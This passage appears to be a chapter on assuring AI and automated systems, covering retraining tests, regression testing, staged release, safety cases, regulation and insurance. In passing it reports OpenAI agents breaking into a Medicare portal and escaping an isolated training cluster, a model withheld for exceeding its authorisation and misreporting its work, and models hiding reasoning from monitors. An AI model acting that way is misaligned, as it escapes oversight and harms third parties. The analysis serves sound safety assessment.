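Testers can look for suppression by keeping whole kinds of input out of the retraining. Suppose the shop sells 30 categories of goods, and the supplier retrains the agent on complaints from 20 of them and tests it on the other ten. If wrongful refusals drop equally in both groups, the agent has probably learned something general about opened goods. If they drop only in the first 20 categories, the supplier has patched those and will have to patch the rest as customers complain. Setting aside a random tenth of all the complaints isn't enough, because the agent will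 have been retrained on near copies of them.

People who did not see the retraining examples should also write some of the tests and sample many replies to each. None of this proves that the failure is gone, because an untried wording may still trigger it. Taking away a permission is a more certain way to prevent the failure. An agent without access to the bank can't make a payment, even if retraining didn't remove the behaviour.

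### When repairs work against each other

Agents are often criticised for giving up too easily and for doing things nobody authorised. OpenAI found that fixing these two failures conflicted in GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was better than earlier ones at avoiding "laziness" when a task meets friction. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it tells users about the work it has done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company therefore decided not to release it. Jain described persistence and staying within scope as a trade-off.

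When a web page refuses an agent's request, a persistent agent looks for another way to get the data. Users want this if the page was merely slow, but OpenAI's agent did the same before it broke into the Medicare portal.

Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 1,000 test tasks. In 900 of them it has another permitted route, and in the other 100 it should stop and ask. The old version presses on 60% of the time in both kinds of task, so it handles 540 + 40 = 580 tasks correctly and takes an unauthorised action in 60. The developers then train it to be more persistent, and it presses on 90% of the time. It now handles 810 + 10 = 820 tasks correctly, which raises its overall score from 58% to 82%, but it takes an unauthorised action in 90 tasks instead of 60.

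OpenAI evidently measured the two behaviours separately and delayed a product because of the worse result. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have released the new version. OpenAI has given no figures, so outsiders can't judge how far short the model fell.

An agent that could always tell the two kinds of obstacle apart would do well on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Until an agent can do that, an external limit makes persistence much less dangerous. If the bank rejects every payment to an unknown account, no such payment will go through, however many routes the shop's payment agent tries.

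### Regression tests and staged release

Developers usually guard against new failures with regression testing, in which they run each new version of the system on every case in a saved collection. The collection should include the failures they have repaired and, more importantly, a large sample of cases the system already handled well.

The developers need to compare the versions case by case. Suppose the old refund agent fails 50 of 10,000 stored requests and the new one fails 30. The new version may have corrected 40 old failures and introduced 20 new ones. Someone should read these 20 regressions before the release, because one may be much more serious than any of the failures that were fixed. If the agent's outputs are sampled randomly, some of the differences will be due to chance, so the developers should run each case where the results differ several times on both versions.

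If the agent still succeeds on all of 3,000 requests chosen at random from those it used to handle well, the zero-failure bound limits the rate of new failures on such requests to about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The test loses its value if the developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes, because the stored requests then become, in effect, training examples, so the developers need a second collection that they rarely use.

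Regression testing might have caught Waymo's fault before it reached the road. The August release changed the predictions, but the failure appeared in a feature Waymo had not meant to change, so tests of the predictions alone could easily have missed it. Recorded stops for school buses would have been more useful, but only with a simulator, because a recording shows what the bus did when the car waited. If the new software makes the car move instead, the simulator has to work out how the bus and the children would have reacted.

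Some failures will get past any stored collection, so developers also release new versions in stages. The shop might send 1% of its requests to the new agent, then 10%, then all of them, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. A small stage limits how many customers a new fault can affect, but it takes a long time to reveal a rare one. If the shop gets 10,000 requests a week, a 1% stage covers 100. A new fault that affects 1 request in 1,000 then has about a 10% chance of showing up in a week. Reaching a 95% chance would take 30 weeks, or three weeks if the stage covered 10% of requests.

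When the new version is a repair, staging also leaves everyone still on the old version exposed to the known fault. Waymo took 12 days to update its whole fleet in November, and this delay probably contributed to the five violations that angered the Austin district. A faster rollout would have ended the exposure sooner but left less time to notice whether the fix had broken something else.

An operator can escape this dilemma by withdrawing the system from the situations in which it fails until the repair has been shown to work. The Austin district asked for this when it demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the school run. Waymo could have given the district the guarantee it wanted for those hours, because a parked car can't pass a bus. The company has since applied the same principle elsewhere. After problems around construction zones in 2026, it restricted driving on freeways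 while it looked for the causes. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA (2026), Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and started returning them to freeways nine days later.

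## What regulators and managers accept in place of a guarantee

Managers and regulators often have to decide whether the evidence for a system is good enough when nobody can guarantee how it will behave. Waymo, for example, decided that it was when it sent its cars back onto freeways, though it almost certainly had no proof that they would handle every construction zone. Managers and regulators may ask for a written argument that the system is safe enough, apply a legal standard, compare the system with the people it replaces, or make sure that someone will pay for any damage.

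### Safety cases

Engineers call the written argument and its evidence a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted it after accidents made people doubt that following design rules was enough to make a plant safe.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that developers of the most capable AI models write safety cases too. Each would state an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for that argument, and the scope within which it holds. The objective would have to be an outcome, so "we used the best available tests" would not qualify. Reviewers would assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuaded them otherwise.

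In one illustrative safety case, the developer aims to show that a model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No practical number of tests could show a rate that low, so the developer argues instead that the model is not capable enough to cause such a disaster even if it tried. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, and evaluators show that the model lacks them. The case allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer has to write a new case.

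Buhl and colleagues don't claim that this sketch would be sufficient. Its weakest step is getting from the ability tests to the figure of 1 in 10 million. A model that fails every test of weapons knowledge is probably less dangerous than one that passes, but the test results can't be used to calculate that figure, so it rests on the experts' judgement. The argument also fails once a model has the dangerous abilities. The developer must then show that its safeguards hold or that the model won't use those abilities, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

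### A short case for the payment agent

The shop can write a one-page safety case for its payment agent because much of the argument rests on the bank's gate, which limits the agent to 1,000 dollars per transfer and 5,000 in any 24 hours. Suppose the staff want to show that if the agent starts making wrongful payments, they have at least a 95% chance of stopping it before the shop loses more than 5,000 dollars.

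They argue that at most 5,000 dollars can leave the account in 24 hours and that they will nearly always stop the agent within that time. The argument depends on three claims.

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,000 dollars leaves the account in any 24 hours | Tests of the gate; a list of every password and key that can move money | Someone has given the agent the online-banking password |
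| At least 95% of the time, the staff notice wrongful payments within 20 hours of the first | Three checks on every payment, which between them caught all 59 bogus invoices in a trial | A thief's invoices would not look like the 59 |
| Someone cuts off the agent's access to the bank within 4 hours of noticing | Four drills, one of them on a Sunday night | The only person who knows how is on holiday |

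Catching 59 out of 59 cases supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure bound. The two time limits add up to 24 hours, so the conclusion follows if all three claims are true.

Specialists call the doubts in the last column defeaters. A team can resolve a defeater by refuting it with further evidence or by openly accepting it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported until the team has resolved the defeaters that affect it, and the same goes for every claim above it, up to the top-level claim. If nobody has found out who else can cut off the agent's access, the shop has no safety case yet, however good the gate is.

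The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may not look hard for defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends also writing a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. Writers can also consult *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which classifies defeaters found in published cases, though its authors have yet to test the classification with users.

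A team should also record why it dismissed a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for this, with a space for the assumption behind the decision. Suppose the shop dismisses the doubt about forged orders because only two purchasing clerks can enter an order. If it later lets a second AI agent enter orders, anyone who reads the form can see that the reason no longer holds.

### When several pieces of evidence share an assumption

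The second claim in the table looks well supported because it rests on three checks. A language model compares each payment with the shop's order records, an ordinary program compares the bank statement with the same records every night, and a clerk looks up anything odd. If each check misses one bogus invoice in ten, and the misses are independent, one bogus invoice in 1,000 gets past all three.

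But all three assume that the order records are genuine. A thief who can slip a false order into the records before sending the invoice will get past the model, the program and the clerk. The trial would not have revealed this if none of the 59 bogus invoices had a matching order. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a thief can do this. The probability that all three checks miss is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%,

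about 50 times the original figure. Adding a fourth check against the same records would only reduce it to 5.0%. If the fourth check instead compared payments with the list of goods received, and also missed one bogus invoice in ten, the figure would fall to about 0.5%.

The gate does not read the orders, so it would still limit the loss to 5,000 dollars a day. But if nobody stopped the agent, the payments could continue until the account was empty.

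*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives rules for combining evidence that take this into account. Each independent piece of evidence adds confidence. Dependent pieces are averaged, so three versions of the same check count for little more than one. If a claim rests on an assumption, the analyst can leave it conditional ("provided that the order records are genuine") or estimate how likely the assumption is to be true and include that in the result, as in the calculation above. The conditional version is often more honest, because the estimate may be a guess, as the 5% was.

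People have long hoped that different kinds of evidence will make up for one another's weaknesses. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* compares this with the hope that software written by separate teams will fail independently. In the experiment with 27 versions of one program, the failures were not independent. Two lines of argument can still be better than one, but a reviewer should ask what each assumes and examine the shared assumptions first.

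Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue against reducing a whole assurance case to one number. They recommend assessing separately how strongly the evidence supports the claim, how thoroughly anyone has searched for reasons to reject it, and which doubts remain. A figure such as "94% confident" gives a manager none of this information.

### How AI developers use safety cases

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers and researchers use the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Most of the proposals they reviewed start with a finished model and argue, in effect, that the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they base the claim that an aircraft is safe on decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. For a language model, such decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt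 an architecture whose reasoning is harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how some of the arguments work. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results are enough. Another proposal counts only harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, and they ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it causes that much damage. The question is fair because the same fault may cause many small incidents first, and a developer who leaves these out of the analysis loses what is probably its best warning.

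They warn of "paper safety", in which a document confirms a decision somebody has already made. I find the criticism persuasive where a safety case relies on tests alone. I am less sure the traditional method would do much better. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, even in the older industries, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics in those industries have long complained that a thick report can give false assurance when nobody can review it properly.

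OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes moving part of the safety argument to an earlier stage by requiring developers to document safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

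According to 卜's news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the proposed procedure requires the case to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. Another team member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the people responsible for the run must answer. The case goes to senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new security vulnerability undermines the case, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

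The dissent is a short countercase, and under the pause, a broken assumption is a reason to stop. A safety case needs such a stopping rule if it is to be more than a report. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a run stops. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they leave out the use of a model inside the company and its release to the public. Feakins and colleagues had made the opposite complaint, that safety cases covered release and neglected development.

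By November, OpenAI was describing something closer to a safety case covering a model's whole life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced, and says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to release. The company relies most on containment and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave.

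In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the September guidelines a good list but does not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the guidelines list risks, and a list includes only the risks somebody thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, since a blocked attempt shows both that the safeguard worked and that the developer was wrong about the model.

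Outsiders will now examine some of OpenAI's claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements that the company signed with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess the following claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
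- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

If a model can hide its reasoning, the fourth claim is false, and the evidence for the second and third becomes much weaker, because tests and searches through old records may miss what the model hides. Apollo would do well to start with the fourth, especially since OpenAI has reported that Astra reveals less in its chain of thought than its predecessor did.

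The assessors can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may say how these removals limit what readers can judge. These terms are better than self-assessment, though thezvi notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

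### What the rules demand

A law can require an outcome, a process or disclosure, and some of the main rules for learned systems differ widely in which of these they require.

| Rule | What it demands | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable"; an appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions | Outcome without a number; disclosure |
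| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, most capable models | The developer defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, then applies them before going ahead | Process |
| Aviation, whole aircraft systems | Catastrophic failures no more often than about once in a billion flight hours | Outcome with a number |
| Aviation, software | Development and checking that become stricter as the consequences of failure get worse | Process |
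| US medical devices, pre-agreed change plans | Changes that stay within a plan the regulator has approved, tested as the plan requires | Process, with agreed pass marks |
| US vehicle recalls | A free remedy that adequately corrects the safety defect | Outcome, checked afterwards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Process |

The EU AI Act does not say how much risk is acceptable. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system decides this first, and an authority may dispute the decision later. Article 15 likewise requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure. The most useful part for a buyer may be the provider's duty to declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured, because the buyer can check a declared figure. The shop's payment agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to ask for these figures in its contract.

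The voluntary Code of Practice gives the developers of the most capable general-purpose models similar freedom. They choose the levels of risk they will accept, explain the choice, and leave a safety margin. This makes sense when regulators know less about a model than its developer does, but the result then depends heavily on how precisely the developer writes its criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve companies' published policies and concluded that discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

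An audit can be worthless if the standard it checks against has not been published. The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* complains that OpenAI would halt development until it had specified safeguards that met its "Critical" standard, but had not published that standard. The post argues that a company can follow such a process perfectly while outsiders learn nothing. An annual audit under Illinois SB 315 will therefore be most useful where the auditor has a written standard that a company could fail. Annual audits are also infrequent for systems that change every few weeks.

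A rule's effect also depends on which models it covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company plans to comply with the EU Act and California's transparency law for frontier AI. It applies to models the company has released, and covers internal use only where a model might get around oversight. The model that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an experimental one that OpenAI never intended to release.

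Aviation has the clearest figure, one failure in a billion hours, but regulators apply it to the aircraft's systems as a whole and don't expect anyone to test software to that level. For the software, they require a disciplined process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation software standard's explanation that methods for predicting reliability from development data "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics in many industries, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

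The usual software process relies on tracing each line of code to a written requirement, and nobody can do this for the parameters of a neural network. The European aviation regulator has therefore proposed "learning assurance", which examines how the developers chose the data, trained the network and checked that it works across a defined range of conditions. This is sensible, but a well-run training process is weaker evidence about behaviour than a requirement traced to a line of code. A designer who needs the billion-hour figure will probably have to add a conventional backup to the network.

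Medical regulation handles new versions best. An American manufacturer can submit a plan with its device that sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what counts as a pass. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The shop could copy this by agreeing with its supplier that any new version of the payment agent must pass the same 598 test invoices before it goes live, and that any change to the gate needs a new contract.

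In a recall, by contrast, the American regulator does not normally approve the repair in advance. It learns whether the repair worked from what happens on the road, as the query into Waymo's school-bus fix shows. This measures the outcome people care about, but it exposes the public to any fault that remains.

The choice between writing exact rules and reviewing arguments depends partly on the drawbacks of each. Buhl and colleagues observe that anyone can read a rule and check whether a company has obeyed it, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a poor one may pass because reviewing it takes judgement. But rules go out of date and give a company no reason to do more than they require. The choice is easy for the shop, which should make its limit on transfers a rule and use a safety case to explain why the limit is low enough and why nothing gets around it.

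AI companies have begun to ask for common standards themselves. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. The proposal would define these thresholds mainly by how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. The proposal also does not settle who would enforce the thresholds.

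### How safe is safe enough

A dispute about what standard a system should meet underlies many of these rules. Some people want no failures, others want the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and others accept a system that does better than a human.

People who demand zero failures are usually thinking of third parties who never agreed to the risk. A child getting off a school bus, for example, gains nothing from a cheaper taxi. The law also doesn't let human drivers pass one stopped school bus in every thousand, and a company that is allowed a quota of failures has less reason to keep improving. thezvi quotes a similar view of AI training from Sean Heelan, who thinks a developer should train its models only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with other people's systems. Heelan writes that if this guarantee is hard to give, that is the lab's problem.

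This is achievable for some properties. A gate can stop every transfer above 1,000 dollars. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet comes close to what Heelan wants, as long as the barrier has no gap. In September, an OpenAI agent found a gap and used it to query a public chatbot. But if a regulator demanded that a chatbot never give harmful advice, the supplier could only withdraw the product or make a promise it could not keep. Honest suppliers would withdraw and lose business to those that made the promise.

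The second benchmark, usually shortened to ALARP, underpins British safety law. Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a safeguard would cost the shop 2,000 dollars a year and prevent 1,000 dollars of losses. Under ALARP the shop should probably buy it even though it would lose money, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. But the shop could refuse to pay a clerk 7,200 dollars a year to recheck all 7,200 invoices if that would prevent only 600 dollars of losses.

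An advantage of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is that meeting a fixed risk target is not enough. If a better safeguard becomes cheap, the duty to reduce risk grows without a change in the law. ALARP also requires a named risk owner to decide which risks to accept and to record why. But the costs and benefits of a safeguard are estimates, and the risk owner has an interest in the result. When the harm falls on outsiders, it seems wrong for the company alone to decide that their protection costs too much, and Feakins and colleagues want users and regulators to take part in that decision.

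ALARP also works badly for the largest risks. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human life, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, but I don't see how. If the harm is infinite, no cost of avoiding it is disproportionate, so ALARP would forbid the model however small the chance.

Comparison with a human has the most direct justification, since the alternative to an imperfect machine is usually an imperfect person. If Waymo's figures for serious crashes are even roughly right, a city that keeps driverless cars off the road until they are perfect will have more people in hospital in the meantime. Performance against this benchmark can also be measured, at least for failures that happen often enough to be counted.

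However, an average can hide a change in who gets hurt. A fleet might have far fewer crashes overall and still be worse than a careful driver around school buses. An error can also spread further than a clerk's single mistake, because a thief who finds a forged invoice that fools one shop's agent can send it to every shop that uses the same model. For some tasks, there is no human record to compare with. For example, no employee has ever spent a week trying thousands of ways into a government server because a web page blocked a request.

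The three benchmarks can apply to the same product. The shop might accept no failures of the transfer limit, ask whether each further safeguard is reasonably practicable, and keep the agent only if it makes fewer wrongful payments than the clerk did. Arguments tend to go wrong when a supplier answers a complaint about one benchmark with evidence about another. For example, if a parent asks why a car passed a stopped school bus, the company doesn't answer the question by saying that its cars crash less often than human drivers do.

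### Warranties and insurance

A buyer who cannot get a guarantee of how a system will behave may accept a warranty against the losses it causes. Suppose the payment agent makes a wrongful payment on 1 in 1,000 invoices, and the average loss is 400 dollars. With 7,200 invoices a year, the shop can expect to lose about 2,900 dollars. Under a warranty, the supplier bears these losses, but the agent still makes about seven wrongful payments a year. The supplier will probably add the expected cost to its price, so the shop's real gain is a predictable bill.

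A warranty can lower the failure rate if it gives the supplier a financial reason to prevent failures. If a repair costs 1,000 dollars a year and halves the losses, a supplier that offers a warranty would save about 1,400 dollars and so has good reason to make the repair. Without a warranty, the supplier would save no money, though it might keep some customers.

This incentive disappears if the supplier then buys insurance that covers every loss at a fixed premium. The insurer can restore it by making the supplier pay the first part of each loss, by charging more after bad years, or by setting conditions. For example, it might charge 3,500 dollars for an agent with no gate and 1,500 for one with a gate and a daily check of the account. The insurer then acts rather like a regulator, with the advantage that it has a financial reason to set conditions that reduce losses. The shop's staff may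 also stop reading the bank statement if they know that someone else will cover every loss.

Insurers also depend on losses being independent, which may not hold when many customers use the same learned system. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing 5,000 dollars. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 100 claims in a typical year, or 500,000 dollars, and the total is usually close to that. If instead one faulty update makes all the agents fail together once in a hundred years, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer owes 50 million dollars in the year of the failure. An insurer that has not set aside enough will be unable to pay. Insurers may therefore exclude faults that affect many customers at once, so buyers have reason to check for such a clause.

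Money is also a poor remedy for some kinds of harm. In the same post on Astra 6.1, thezvi argues that some interference by OpenAI's experiments would be acceptable if the damage stayed well within the company's ability to pay and it did pay, but that potentially unlimited damage would be very different. Payment cannot undo some smaller harms either, such as when an agent emails someone's medical details to a stranger.

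### A statement that a manager can use

Suppose the payment agent has paid an invoice twice, and the manager asks the supplier for an assurance. The supplier might write:

"Our payment agent has been rigorously tested and has safeguards and round-the-clock monitoring. We have fixed the recent issue and are confident it will not happen again."

This statement could be entirely sincere, but it gives the manager nothing to check before the next failure or to do after it. A useful statement would be more like the following.

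| Part | What the supplier states |
|---|---|
| Property | The agent does not pay an invoice that the shop does not owe, or pay any invoice twice. |
| Version | Agent 2.4 with gate 1.3. The statement lapses if either changes. |
| Conditions | Invoices in English for up to 1,000 dollars, from the 40 suppliers on the bank's list, until 31 March. All other invoices go to a clerk. |
| Rate | At most 1 wrongful payment in 200 invoices. Whatever the agent does, no transfer exceeds 1,000 dollars, and no more than 5,000 dollars leaves the account in any 24 hours. |
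| Confidence | 95% for the rate. Two people checked the agent's handling of 598 invoices, drawn at random from last year's, and found no wrongful payment. The limits on transfers rest on the gate and need no confidence level. |
| Assumptions | Every payment passes through the gate. Only the purchasing clerks can enter orders. New invoices resemble last year's. |
| Detection time | The checks notice at least 95% of wrongful payments within 20 hours, at 95% confidence. They caught all 59 in a trial, including some with forged orders. |
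| Response | Within 4 hours of an alarm, the duty manager cuts off the agent's access to the bank and asks the bank to recall the payment. The agent stays off until the supplier has explained the failure in writing. |

The second statement looks less reassuring because it includes the possibility that the agent will fail. At 600 invoices a month, a rate of 1 in 200 would mean three wrongful payments, and the manager may decide that this is too many. She can then ask for a longer test, a lower limit or a clerk to check the larger invoices, and she knows roughly how much each would help. If she accepts the risk, she should sign the statement as the risk's owner and include the date when she will review it.
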